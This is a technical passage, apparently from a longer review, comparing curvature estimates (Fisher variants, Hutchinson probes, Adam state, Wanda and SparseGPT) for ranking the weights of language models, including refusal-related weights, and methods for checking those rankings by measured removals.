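The diagonal score needs a curvature value, $H_{ii}$, for every weight. Computing these values exactly takes roughly one extra pass through the model per weight, which is impractical for a model with eight billion weights. Le Cun and colleagues reduced the computation by ignoring interactions between units in the same layer, so even their diagonal is approximate in a network with several layers. Researchers working on language models use substitutes that take less computation, most of them built from first derivatives. These need only one stored number per weight (32 gigabytes for eight billion weights at 32-bit precision), but each ranks some weights wrongly, and more data does not always help.

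### Gauss-Newton and the true Fisher

A language model computes a number called a logit, $f_k$, for each possible next token $k$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. The weights affect the loss $\ell$ only through the logits, so the chain rule splits the Hessian for one prediction into two parts:

$$H = J^\top \Lambda J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k}\, \nabla^2_w f_k$$

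Here $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is only the first part. The omitted part contains the residuals $\partial \ell / \partial f_k$, which measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the label. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives a bound on the error that shrinks with the residuals and reaches zero when the model fits the data perfectly.

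For a softmax output the diagonal of $G$ has a simple form. Write $v_k = \partial f_k / \partial w_i$ for the effect of weight $i$ on logit $k$. Then

$$G_{ii} = \sum_k p_k v_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k v_k\Big)^2$$

This curvature estimate is the variance of the weight's effects on the logits, with each token counted in proportion to its predicted probability. A weight that raises every logit equally gets a curvature of zero, which is correct because such a change leaves the softmax output the same. The estimate is never negative, whereas a diagonal entry of the true Hessian can be negative away from a minimum.

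Calculating $G_{ii}$ directly takes one backward pass for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, at every position in the text. The Fisher information gives the same quantity by sampling. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to $w_i$ is $v_y - \sum_k p_k v_k$, so its average square over labels $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions is again the variance:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial w_i} \right)^2 \right] = G_{ii}$$

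In practice, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, draws a token from the predicted distribution, treats it as the label, and squares the resulting gradient. Each sample requires one forward and one backward pass.

The Fisher and the Hessian agree when the part of the Hessian that the Fisher omits vanishes or averages out. This happens if the model predicts every label with certainty, or if its probabilities match the frequencies of labels in the data, so that the residuals cancel. Training on ordinary text pushes a model towards matching those frequencies. On a set of harmful answers that the model would rarely give, the probabilities don't match, and the residuals are large and mostly point in the same direction. For the weights of the final output matrix, the Fisher and the Hessian also agree exactly, because the logits are linear in those weights.

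Another drawback of the true Fisher for finding safety-relevant weights is that it ignores the given labels. At the first token of a response, it is the same whether the calibration data contain a refusal or a harmful answer. At later tokens, the given response matters only as context for the next prediction. The true Fisher therefore measures how sensitive the model's predictions on those texts are to changes in the weights, rather than the curvature of the loss on a particular response.

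### Squared gradients on given labels

The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data instead of sampling them:

$$\tilde F_{ii} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \frac{\partial \log p(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial w_i} \right)^2$$

The empirical Fisher takes as much computation as one sampled Fisher estimate but skips the sampling step. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a compression method for language models, justifies using it by assuming that the model puts all its probability on the correct label. But when that assumption is exactly true, the gradient is zero, so both matrices are zero and contain no information.

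Kunstner and colleagues object that the empirical Fisher takes its labels from the data rather than the model, so it is not a sample estimate of the Fisher. The difference can be large even for a single prediction. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the given token, the Hessian and the true Fisher with respect to that token's logit are both $p(1-p)$, while the empirical Fisher is the squared gradient, $(1-p)^2$.

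| Probability of the given token | Hessian and true Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The empirical Fisher is 99 times too small for the highly probable token and 99 times too large for the improbable one. These errors cancel on average if tokens occur as often as the model predicts. With two possible tokens, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the average is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is the correct value.

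Safety datasets usually consist of responses chosen for their content, so the errors may not cancel. A model trained to refuse harmful requests gives a low probability to the opening words of a harmful answer and a high probability to a standard refusal. Squared gradients then tend to be far too large on the harmful answers and far too small on the refusals, and a comparison of the two scores will partly reflect how probable the responses were. Researchers can avoid this by sampling responses from the model itself, without filtering them or altering the sampling probabilities. The squared gradient at each token is then an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, but the true Fisher is not specific to any particular response.

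Kunstner and colleagues reject two common defences of the empirical Fisher. The first is that it fits the formal definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix if the chain rule is applied at the probability of the given label instead of at the logits. They accept this, but a good fit then no longer guarantees that the neglected part of the Hessian is small. That part contains the factor $-1/p$, which is still −1 when the model predicts the label perfectly. The second defence is that the empirical Fisher approaches the true one at a minimum if the model fits the data well. They argue that the conditions for this are unlikely to hold in practice. They conclude that the empirical Fisher is "not guaranteed to capture any useful second-order information".

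Errors in the estimated curvature matrix do more damage when the matrix is inverted. Kunstner and colleagues demonstrate the damage in optimisation, where an algorithm multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix. Inversion turns the smallest entries into the largest, so an entry of 0.0001 that should have been 0.01 makes a step 100 times too long. A diagonal saliency score multiplies by the entry itself, so the same error only moves a weight further down the ranking. If every entry is wrong by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change.

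In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use the empirical Fisher, without inverting it, in a method for removing hazardous knowledge. They compute its diagonal on a retain set and, within the layers they edit, block changes to the weights with the highest 1% of diagonal values. This needs only a rough ranking of the weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon needs an inverse, so it is more exposed to the criticism.

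Avoiding inversion only partly protects the top of a ranking, though. Even without inversion, improbable labels can push the wrong weights to the top, and highly probable labels can make the right ones drop out. Kunstner and colleagues consider false conclusions about networks "arguably more worrisome" than a slower optimiser, and identifying the wrong weights as safety-relevant would be one such conclusion.

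Papers and code libraries use "Fisher" for several matrices that are not interchangeable. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) lists four versions in use: one takes the full expectation over the model's labels, one uses sampled labels, one uses observed labels, and one averages gradients over a batch before squaring them.

### Random probes of the Hessian

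Hutchinson's method estimates the diagonal of the Hessian itself, with no assumption about labels. It draws a random vector $z$ whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, computes the product $Hz$, and multiplies the result by $z$ entry by entry:

$$\hat H_{ii} = z_i (Hz)_i = H_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij} z_i z_j$$

The signs are independent, so the terms containing other entries of $H$ average to zero over many draws, leaving only $H_{ii}$. Software can compute $Hz$ without forming $H$ by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and $z$, so each probe takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

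The interactions that the diagonal score ignores add noise to these curvature estimates. For weight $i$, the estimate from a single probe has variance $\sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}^2$, the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in that weight's row. In the earlier three-weight network, weight 1 has curvature 4 and an interaction of 3.8 with weight 2, so one probe gives either 7.8 or 0.2. Half the time, weight 1 would wrongly rank far below weight 3, whose estimate is exact because it doesn't interact with the other weights. Averaging ten probes reduces the typical error for weight 1 to about 1.2.

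In *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2026) compared Hutchinson and empirical Fisher diagonals on image classifiers. They scored the weights of untrained networks, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and trained the rest. Their basic experiment used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of small images. They computed the scores from ten images per class, used ten Hutchinson probes, and ran everything with three random seeds. The unpruned network reached 93.9% accuracy.

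| Ranking | 90% of weights removed | 98% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.4 | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| Magnitude | 92.9 | 88.5 | 76.5 |
| SNIP | 92.7 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| $w_i^2 \tilde F_{ii}$ (empirical Fisher) | 92.5 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| $w_i^2 \hat H_{ii}$ (Hutchinson) | 92.7 | 90.5 | 88.4 |

The choice of score hardly matters when 90% of the weights are removed. When 99% are removed, the Hutchinson score is about two points ahead of the empirical Fisher and twelve ahead of magnitude, which does worse than random. The 99% result is a better test for safety purposes than most pruning results, because keeping only 1% of the weights makes the outcome depend on the top of the ranking. But the network then trained for 160 epochs, which can compensate for many badly chosen weights.

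Navarrete and colleagues call both diagonals unbiased, which is true of Hutchinson's method but not of the empirical Fisher. They attribute the gap to using untrained networks, since the Fisher and the Hessian agree only near convergence. When they pruned trained networks, the Fisher scores improved greatly and matched the Hutchinson scores. This result is more encouraging for fully trained language models, at least when the calibration data resemble the training data.

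They also tested scores that combine the gradient with curvature, as a safety loss requires. They suspect that these scores did not beat curvature alone at the highest sparsities because gradients at initialisation are too noisy to help. Another possible reason is the sign of the gradient term in their formula. They print the score as $|w_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2} w_i^2 H_{ii}|$, but deleting a weight changes the loss by $-w_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2} w_i^2 H_{ii}$ to second order. With a plus sign, the formula estimates the effect of doubling the weight. For a weight of 1 with gradient 0.5 and curvature 1, the estimated change from deletion is zero, while the printed formula gives 1.

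### Reusing Adam's running averages

Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_2)\, \bar g_t^{\,2}$$

Here $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient over the batch at step $t$. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ averages over roughly the last thousand steps. Using $v_t$ as the curvature estimate requires no computation beyond training itself. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) points out that this estimate combines three approximations: it drops the off-diagonal entries, uses observed labels, and lags behind the current weights.

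Adam also squares the gradient after averaging over the batch, which can change the ranking. For a batch of $B$ independent examples, the expected value of $\bar g^2$ is the squared mean gradient plus $1/B$ of the variance. If the mean is zero for every weight, averaging first divides all the entries by $B$. Otherwise, weights with a consistent gradient score relatively higher. Suppose one weight has mean gradient 0 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. Squaring example by example gives 1 and 0.29, but with batches of 64 the values are 0.016 and 0.044, which reverses the order.

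In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. They alternated pruning with training, selecting weights to remove at 50 points, and compared Adam's running average with a freshly computed empirical Fisher. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The unpruned model scored 27.60.

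| Source of the curvature | 70% of weights removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's running average | 30.77 | 43.84 |
| Recomputed on 128 samples | 31.32 | 44.51 |
| Recomputed on 512 samples | 30.96 | 43.79 |
| Recomputed on 2,048 samples | 31.17 | 43.96 |

Recomputing the Fisher did not consistently improve the results. Replacing the curvature score made a bigger difference. At 90% removal, the best magnitude ranking gave 47.62 and the best first-order ranking gave 54.30. So the shortcut works for this kind of gradual compression. The test provides little evidence about individual weights, though, because the remaining weights kept training after every round of removal.

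The shortcut is also hard to use in safety work. Publicly released models usually come without the optimiser's state, and even when it is available, the running average reflects the training text rather than refusals. Running Adam on refusals would produce new values but would also change the weights. Setting the learning rate to zero would prevent that, but the procedure would then just compute an empirical Fisher with batch-averaged gradients, and it would still require all the gradient passes.

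### The curvature of one layer's output

Wanda and SparseGPT avoid the curvature of the final loss and measure how much a single layer's output changes. Take a layer with weight matrix $W$, and let $X$ hold the layer's inputs on the calibration data, with one row per input feature and one column per token. If pruning turns $W$ into $\hat W$, the squared error in the output is

$$E = \lVert (\hat W - W) X \rVert_F^2$$

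Each row of $W$ produces a separate output, so the rows don't interact. Changing one row by $\Delta$ adds an error of $\Delta X X^\top \Delta^\top$, whose Hessian is $H = 2XX^\top$ for every row. The error is quadratic and has zero gradient at the original weights, so the second-order term gives it exactly.

Ilin and Richtarik (2025), in *Thanos*, derive both methods from this Hessian. Let $x_q$ be the row of $X$ for input feature $q$. The diagonal entry is $H_{qq} = 2\lVert x_q \rVert_2^2$, and putting it into the Optimal Brain Damage formula gives

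$$s_{kq} = \tfrac{1}{2} H_{qq} w_{kq}^2 = \left( |w_{kq}|\, \lVert x_q \rVert_2 \right)^2$$

Wanda's score is the square root of this, so it ranks the weights in the same order.

SparseGPT puts the same Hessian into the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula instead. Because $H^{-1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(XX^\top)^{-1}$, the score becomes

$$s_{kq} = \frac{w_{kq}^2}{2[H^{-1}]_{qq}} = \frac{w_{kq}^2}{[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

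SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights in the row to compensate for each deletion. It works through the matrix from left to right and adjusts only the weights to the right of the current one. This lets all rows share one inverse Hessian, which reduces the computation.

For a square layer with $c$ inputs, Wanda's compute grows as $c^2 \log c$ and SparseGPT's as $c^3$. *SwiftPrune* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured 109 seconds for Wanda, 361 for SparseGPT and about 2 for magnitude pruning on LLaMA2-7B.

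SparseGPT's score uses the inverse of $XX^\top$, which doesn't exist if the calibration data have fewer tokens than the layer has input features, or if some features are exact linear combinations of others. Kang and colleagues describe the same remedy that Hassibi and Stork used, which is to add a constant to the diagonal. A very large constant would outweigh the curvature and make the diagonal entries of the inverse nearly equal, so the score would rank weights almost entirely by magnitude. Because the constant affects the score, anyone using SparseGPT to rank weights should report its size.

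### Why large activations make magnitude unreliable

In language models, a few input features are far larger than the rest. Curvature in a layer grows with the square of the input, so a feature 100 times larger than another gives its weights 10,000 times the curvature. Ranking two such weights by magnitude gives the wrong order if the weight on the larger feature is the smaller one, but by less than a factor of 100. For example, a weight of 0.01 on a feature with norm 100 has a Wanda score of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on a feature with norm 1 scores only 0.5, although its magnitude is 50 times greater.

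*Less is MoE* (2026) shows that a model's performance can depend heavily on a few such features. The study scored hidden units in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a model that routes each token through only some of its processing blocks. Twelve units had empirical Fisher scores about 1,000 times the average and activations in the extreme upper tail. Setting those twelve to zero cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.9% to 0.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell less, from 59.3% to 53.4%.

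The likely mechanism involves the first token of the text, which normally receives a large share of the model's attention. Removing the twelve units cut that share by roughly 70% in the middle layers. Long answers, which need many steps of stable attention, broke down into repetition or came out empty. The study did not compare the twelve units with equally active ones, so it is unclear whether anything besides their high activity sets them apart. The result is still rare direct evidence about the top of a curvature ranking, where the empirical Fisher found units that the model needed. However, these units serve general purposes and probably score high on any text, including refusals.

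The effect of large activations also appears in pruned models. Jang and colleagues used each method to remove 70% of the weights from four models, then measured perplexity on WikiText-2 without retraining.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.47 | 44,000 | 69.91 | 26.02 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | 212.6 | 44.41 | 21.28 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Base | 7.82 | 580,000 | 60.77 | 27.95 |
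| Qwen-3-8B-Base | 6.93 | 2,200,000 | 50.17 | 20.43 |

Neither magnitude pruning nor Wanda adjusts the remaining weights, so the gap between them comes from which weights they remove. SparseGPT chooses weights differently and also adjusts the rest, so its further lead may come from either or both. Most of these differences disappeared after retraining, when perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B was 7.72 for magnitude pruning, 8.06 for Wanda and 7.74 for SparseGPT.

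The gap is smaller at lower sparsity, though still large. With half the weights of LLaMA2-7B removed, Kang and colleagues report 44.37 for magnitude, 8.01 for Wanda and 7.91 for SparseGPT. They also report 9.36 for the unpruned model, which is worse than the Wanda and SparseGPT results, so the baseline probably comes from a different measurement.

Magnitude has another weakness when one ranking covers the whole model. Jang and colleagues found that typical weight sizes differ between the parts of an attention layer. With a single cutoff for all of OPT-125M, pruning by magnitude removed almost all the value and output matrices and left the query and key matrices fairly dense. At 90% removal, replacing per-layer cutoffs with a single one raised perplexity from 47.62 to 54.79 with magnitude, but lowered it slightly, from 44.49 to 43.84, with the second-order score.

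### A layer's output is not a behaviour

Neither the final loss nor any behaviour enters the calculation of a Wanda or SparseGPT score, and comparing Wanda with the Fisher shows exactly what is missing. For one token, the gradient of the final loss with respect to weight $w_{kq}$ is $\delta_k x_q$, where $\delta_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output $k$. The Fisher diagonal averages $\delta_k^2 x_q^2$, while Wanda uses $x_q^2$ alone and so treats every output as equally important. (K-FAC keeps a factor for the inputs and another for the outputs.)

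Wanda can give two weights the same score even when only one of them affects refusals. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and later layers use the first to decide whether to refuse and ignore the second. Two equal weights on the same input, one feeding each output, get identical Wanda scores. Deleting the weight that feeds the first output could end the refusals, while deleting the other would do nothing. Changing the calibration data wouldn't separate them, because it multiplies the scores of all weights on a given input by the same factor.

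Layer-output scores are also not comparable between layers. An error in an early layer's output may grow or shrink before it reaches the final prediction, and the score doesn't measure that change. Jang and colleagues note that such methods therefore have to set a separate cutoff for each layer. A list of the highest Wanda scores in a whole model may just show where activations are largest.

Both methods also assume that a layer's inputs stay the same as on the calibration data. In *D²Prune*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary web text, a common choice for calibration, with WinoGrande, a reasoning test, and found clear shifts in the size of input features in the tenth layer of LLaMA-2-7B. They added terms for this shift to the score and report about 10% lower perplexity. In a safety study, switching from plain requests to adversarial ones could shift the inputs in the same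 way.

### Checking an estimate

The simplest check on a curvature estimate is to repeat it. A researcher can split the calibration data into random halves, score the weights on each, and count how many of the top-ranked weights appear in both lists. This overlap is more informative than a correlation over all weights, which can be high even if the top weights mostly differ. With Hutchinson's method, the repeat should also use new random vectors. Good agreement rules out sampling noise but not systematic error. For example, improbable labels inflate the empirical Fisher in both halves.

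Varying the number of samples shows whether the estimate has settled. If gradients followed a normal distribution with mean zero, an average of 128 squared gradients would have a typical error of $\sqrt{2/128}$, or 12.5%. Real gradients have heavier tails, which makes the error larger. *Less is MoE* observes that a few examples with large gradients dominate the average and gives this as a reason small samples suffice. This dominance could equally mean that the ranking depends on whether the sample includes those examples. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain recordings, warns that with few samples noise dominates the empirical Fisher and can hide the parameters that matter.

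Published tests of sample size mostly measure the accuracy of a pruned model, which is a lenient standard. *Less is MoE* removed half of the hidden units in a model's expert blocks, using between 16 and 512 samples to compute the saliency scores, and adopted 128 as enough. Accuracy on MMLU was 50.3% with both 16 and 128 samples, but accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31.6% with 16 to 35.0% with 128 and 40.9% with 512. Each saliency score averaged over the thousands of weights in a unit, so scores for single weights should need more data.

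More data can make results worse. Navarrete and colleagues removed 95% of the weights in ResNet-18, ranking them by the raw Fisher diagonal, which omits the factor $w_i^2$. Final accuracy fell from 92.0% with one image per class to 79.8% with ten, 64.5% with a hundred and 34.5% with a thousand. With all 5,000 images per class, it was 90.0% in one experiment and 34.3% in another with the same settings, and accuracy varied greatly between random seeds. With the raw Hutchinson diagonal, accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 92.5% throughout. This suggests a fault in the Fisher score, since sampling noise would shrink as the sample grew.

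The number of Hutchinson probes made almost no difference to accuracy in the same network. One probe took 1.75 seconds and gave 91.3% accuracy, while 100 probes took 88 seconds and gave 91.1%. One probe was therefore enough to choose which 5% of the weights to keep before training, but it may not be enough to pick out the top 0.001% in a trained model, where noise in single entries matters much more.

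Negative entries on the Hessian's diagonal are another warning sign, because there are none at a minimum of the loss. In *Marvelous Minified Models*, Harang and Sanders (2023) checked their estimates by calculating exact second derivatives for a trained malware detector on a sample of 100,000 files, and found that only about two-thirds of the scores were non-negative. Pruning the lowest scores first did worse than pruning at random. Weights with little effect had scores near zero, while influential weights had large positive or negative scores, so pruning removed the influential weights with large negative scores first.

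In the same network, squared gradients barely correlated with the exact second derivatives, yet they worked much better for pruning. Accurate curvature can therefore rank weights poorly when the network isn't at a minimum, and a good pruning result doesn't show that the curvature estimate is accurate. Squared gradients are never negative, so they can't show that the network isn't at a minimum. Negative second derivatives would show this, but finding them requires an exact calculation or Hutchinson's method with enough probes to tell true negative values from noise. If many values are truly negative, the diagonal score's assumption that the network is at a minimum is wrong for that loss.

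Entries close to zero are harder to interpret. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) notes that gradients shrink when a model is confident, which hides the importance of the weights behind its correct predictions. It proposes reversing the signs of the logits when computing the Fisher, which keeps the gradients large, but the result no longer estimates the curvature of the original loss. The exact curvature also shrinks, since $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as the predicted probability $p$ approaches 1. A model that refuses with near certainty may therefore show almost no curvature on its refusals, even at the weights that produce them. A near-zero score can mean either that a weight is unimportant or that the loss is flat near the weight's current value but rises steeply further away, and the estimate alone can't distinguish the two.

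## Checking a ranking against measured removals

A researcher can check whether a weight with a near-zero score is unimportant by setting it to zero and running the model again. Nobody can do this for all eight billion weights, but a few thousand removals can show whether the score ranks weights roughly correctly and whether the top-ranked weights are among the most important.

### How to run the check

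The check has to measure what the score predicts. A score that keeps the gradient and its sign predicts a signed change in loss, so a researcher should compare it with the loss after removal minus the loss before. A Fisher score without the gradient predicts the KL divergence between the original and altered models' output probabilities, which measures how far the output moves but not whether the loss rises. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that the Fisher information is the Hessian of this divergence. The divergence has no first-order term, so the score doesn't need the assumption that training has converged. A researcher should compare such a score with the measured KL divergence first, then with the loss. Wanda's prediction of the error in a layer's output is exact by construction when one weight is removed, so only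 the final loss or the model's behaviour is a real test of its ranking.

The sample should cover the whole range of scores, with extra weights from the top. If a located set holds 50,000 of a model's eight billion weights, a uniform sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. A better method is to divide the ranking into bands, such as the top 1,000, ranks 1,001 to 10,000 and ranks 10,001 to 100,000, and draw the same number of weights from each. The results should be reported separately for each band, because a correlation over such a sample isn't the correlation over the whole model.

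The researcher sets each sampled weight to zero in turn, leaves the others unchanged, records the loss on the calibration data and restores the weight. Every measurement must use the same examples, because the loss varies much more between batches of prompts than it does after one removal. Repeating the measurements on fresh examples from the same source helps explain why a ranking fails. If the predicted order matches the measured order on the calibration data but not on the fresh examples, the score depends too much on the calibration examples. If it matches on neither, the approximation or the curvature estimate is inaccurate.

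Measured removals are much better at exposing false positives than at finding important weights that received low scores. If 1,000 such weights were scattered among the low scores of an eight-billion-weight model, 10,000 random removals would have about a 1 in 800 chance of hitting one.

### When one weight has too small an effect

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from the feed-forward layers of four small transformers, two trained with almost all their weights fixed at zero and two ordinary dense models. The resulting change in average loss ranged from above $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-6}$, where it was no larger than the numerical noise. In Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million weights, removing any one of the sampled weights changed the loss by less than $10^{-4}$. Most single-weight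 effects are probably smaller still in a model a hundred times larger.

Part of this noise comes from how computers store numbers. Between 2 and 4, a typical range for a language model's loss, adjacent 32-bit numbers are about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ apart. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, they are 0.016 apart. Averaging the loss over many tokens at higher precision helps, but it doesn't undo rounding inside the model. A researcher can measure the noise by running the unmodified model twice with different batching, and should treat weights as tied if their measured effects differ by less than that noise. Otherwise the measured order is partly random, and even a perfect score would correlate poorly with it.

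Removing weights in groups with similar scores makes the effect large enough to measure. If 1,000 weights each raise the loss by $10^{-7}$, removing them together raises it by $10^{-4}$, as long as interactions between them are small. The weights in a group should also have predicted effects of the same sign. If each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would typically be only about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) raises a similar objection to testing a set of weights with random perturbations. Positive and negative curvature can cancel, so a small change in loss doesn't prove the set is insensitive. Summing the absolute values of separate changes avoids this cancellation.

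Another design removes many random, overlapping groups. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses it to test scores for pieces of a model's input. The paper adds up the scores in each group to predict the effect of removing that group, then computes the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects, called the linear datamodeling score. The same procedure works for weights. Harang and Sanders instead used random groups to estimate each neuron's effect. They switched off random sets of neurons, recorded the loss each time, and fitted a linear regression to the results. Random groups rarely contain many of the top-ranked weights, though, so a safety study should also remove the top-ranked groups.

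### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers usually compare predicted and measured orders with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of weight $i$, and there are $N$ weights without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose a score orders 1,000 weights perfectly, except that it swaps ranks 1–10 with ranks 11–20. Twenty weights are each ten places off, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2{,}000$ and Spearman's $\rho = 0.99999$, yet the score's top ten contains none of the true top ten. Even if the true top ten fell to ranks 101–110 and the next hundred weights each moved up ten places, $\rho$ would still be 0.9993.

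These errors barely affect the correlation because it gives every rank equal importance, and nearly all the ranks lie outside the top ten. They are visible in the overlap between the predicted and measured top $k$. By chance, the two sets would share $k^2/N$ weights on average, which is 0.1 here.

Overlap can be too strict a measure when effects are nearly equal. Suppose removing any one of the true top ten weights raises the loss by 1.00, but the score ranks the next ten highest. The overlap is zero whether removing each of those raises the loss by 0.99 or by only 0.01. Dividing the total measured effect of the predicted top ten by that of the true top ten separates these cases, giving 99% in the first and 1% in the second.

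### Removing feature maps from image classifiers

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) compared several scores with the measured effects of removing feature maps. Feature maps are the output channels of a convolutional layer, and each depends on many weights. One of their networks, VGG-16, has 4,224 of them. They fine-tuned it to recognise 200 species of bird, then removed each map in turn and recorded the absolute change in training loss. They ran the same kind of comparison on four other combinations of network and data.

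The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and the measured effects. The first-order score multiplies a map's activation by its gradient, takes the absolute value for each example, and then averages. "Diagonal" is the paper's version of Optimal Brain Damage.

| Network and data | Magnitude, within layers | Diagonal, within layers | First-order, within layers | Magnitude, all layers | Diagonal, all layers | First-order, all layers |
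|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The diagonal score usually beat magnitude, but its correlation varied from 0.21 to 0.72. It also varied within a single network. In VGG-16 trained on birds, it was 0.78 in the second layer and 0.36 in the fourth. A good result on one model or layer is therefore weak evidence about another.

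Within layers, the first-order score always did at least as well as the diagonal. Across layers, it did badly until the researchers rescaled the scores in each layer, which raised its correlations to between 0.55 and 0.78. Part of the problem may be that their formula averages over the positions in a feature map, while the predicted change in loss is the sum over those positions. The formula therefore understates the effect of large maps relative to small ones. Safety researchers comparing weights across a whole model would do better to avoid such averages.

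The diagonal score also took 30 times as long to compute as the first-order score, and the full cycle of pruning and retraining took three times as long. Molchanov and colleagues estimated the diagonal score with Hutchinson's method, using ten random vectors on each of 1,000 small batches. They note that a more efficient implementation could be only 50% slower.

These correlations give little evidence about whether the top of the ranking is right. In the two VGG-16 layers that the researchers plotted, removing many of the maps had almost no effect on the loss, and removing a few had a large effect. The correlation therefore depends mostly on the order of the maps with little effect, and the researchers don't report how much the two rankings overlap among the most important maps.

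Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, later reported correlations above 0.93 between their scores and the squared change in loss for networks trained on ImageNet. The squared change doesn't show whether the loss rose or fell. They also found that adding up $w_i g_i$ to score a large group of weights and then squaring the total correlated very poorly with the measured effect, because the average gradients were close to zero. Squaring each weight's contribution before adding worked better.

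### Removing most of a network in small steps

Laurent and colleagues tested how well pruning by different scores preserves the loss when most of a network's weights are removed. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST digits and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and PreActResNet18, for CIFAR-10 images. They trained each network with five random seeds, then pruned it in 140 steps, recomputing the scores at every step without retraining. The table shows the change in training loss with the best setting they found for each score.

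| Network | Weights removed | Magnitude | Diagonal | First-order | First-order plus diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 98.85% | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11 | 95.6% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| PreActResNet18 | 95.6% | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Keeping the gradient term helped in the MNIST network and PreActResNet18. The diagonal score assumes the gradient is zero, which stops being true once the first weights are removed. In VGG11, the three loss-based scores were too close to tell apart, given the variation between seeds. Adding curvature to the gradient term brought only small gains in any network.

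The differences in behaviour were sometimes much larger than the differences in loss. In the MNIST network, pruning by the diagonal score raised the error rate by 65 percentage points and pruning by the first-order score raised it by 16, although the losses differed by a factor of only about 1.6. A safety study should therefore measure how often the model refuses as well as its loss on refusals.

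When the researchers pruned in a single step using the diagonal score, with no penalty for removing large weights, the loss diverged for all five seeds. Smaller steps help because the Taylor expansion is more accurate over short distances. Removing fewer weights at each successive step worked best. With equal steps, the researchers needed about ten times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Small steps also explain why the first-order score did nearly as well as the one with curvature. Recomputing the gradient after each step captures the change in slope that curvature would otherwise supply. These results describe the loss immediately after pruning, and in the two larger networks that loss was only weakly related to accuracy after retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) questions the same link with 37,000 trained models.

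The experiment tests whole pruned networks, not the order of individual weights. But only about 3,000 of the MNIST network's 260,000 weights remained at the end, so the result depended on keeping important ones. Laurent and colleagues observe that pruning studies almost never report the change in loss that their scores are meant to predict.

### Checks on language models

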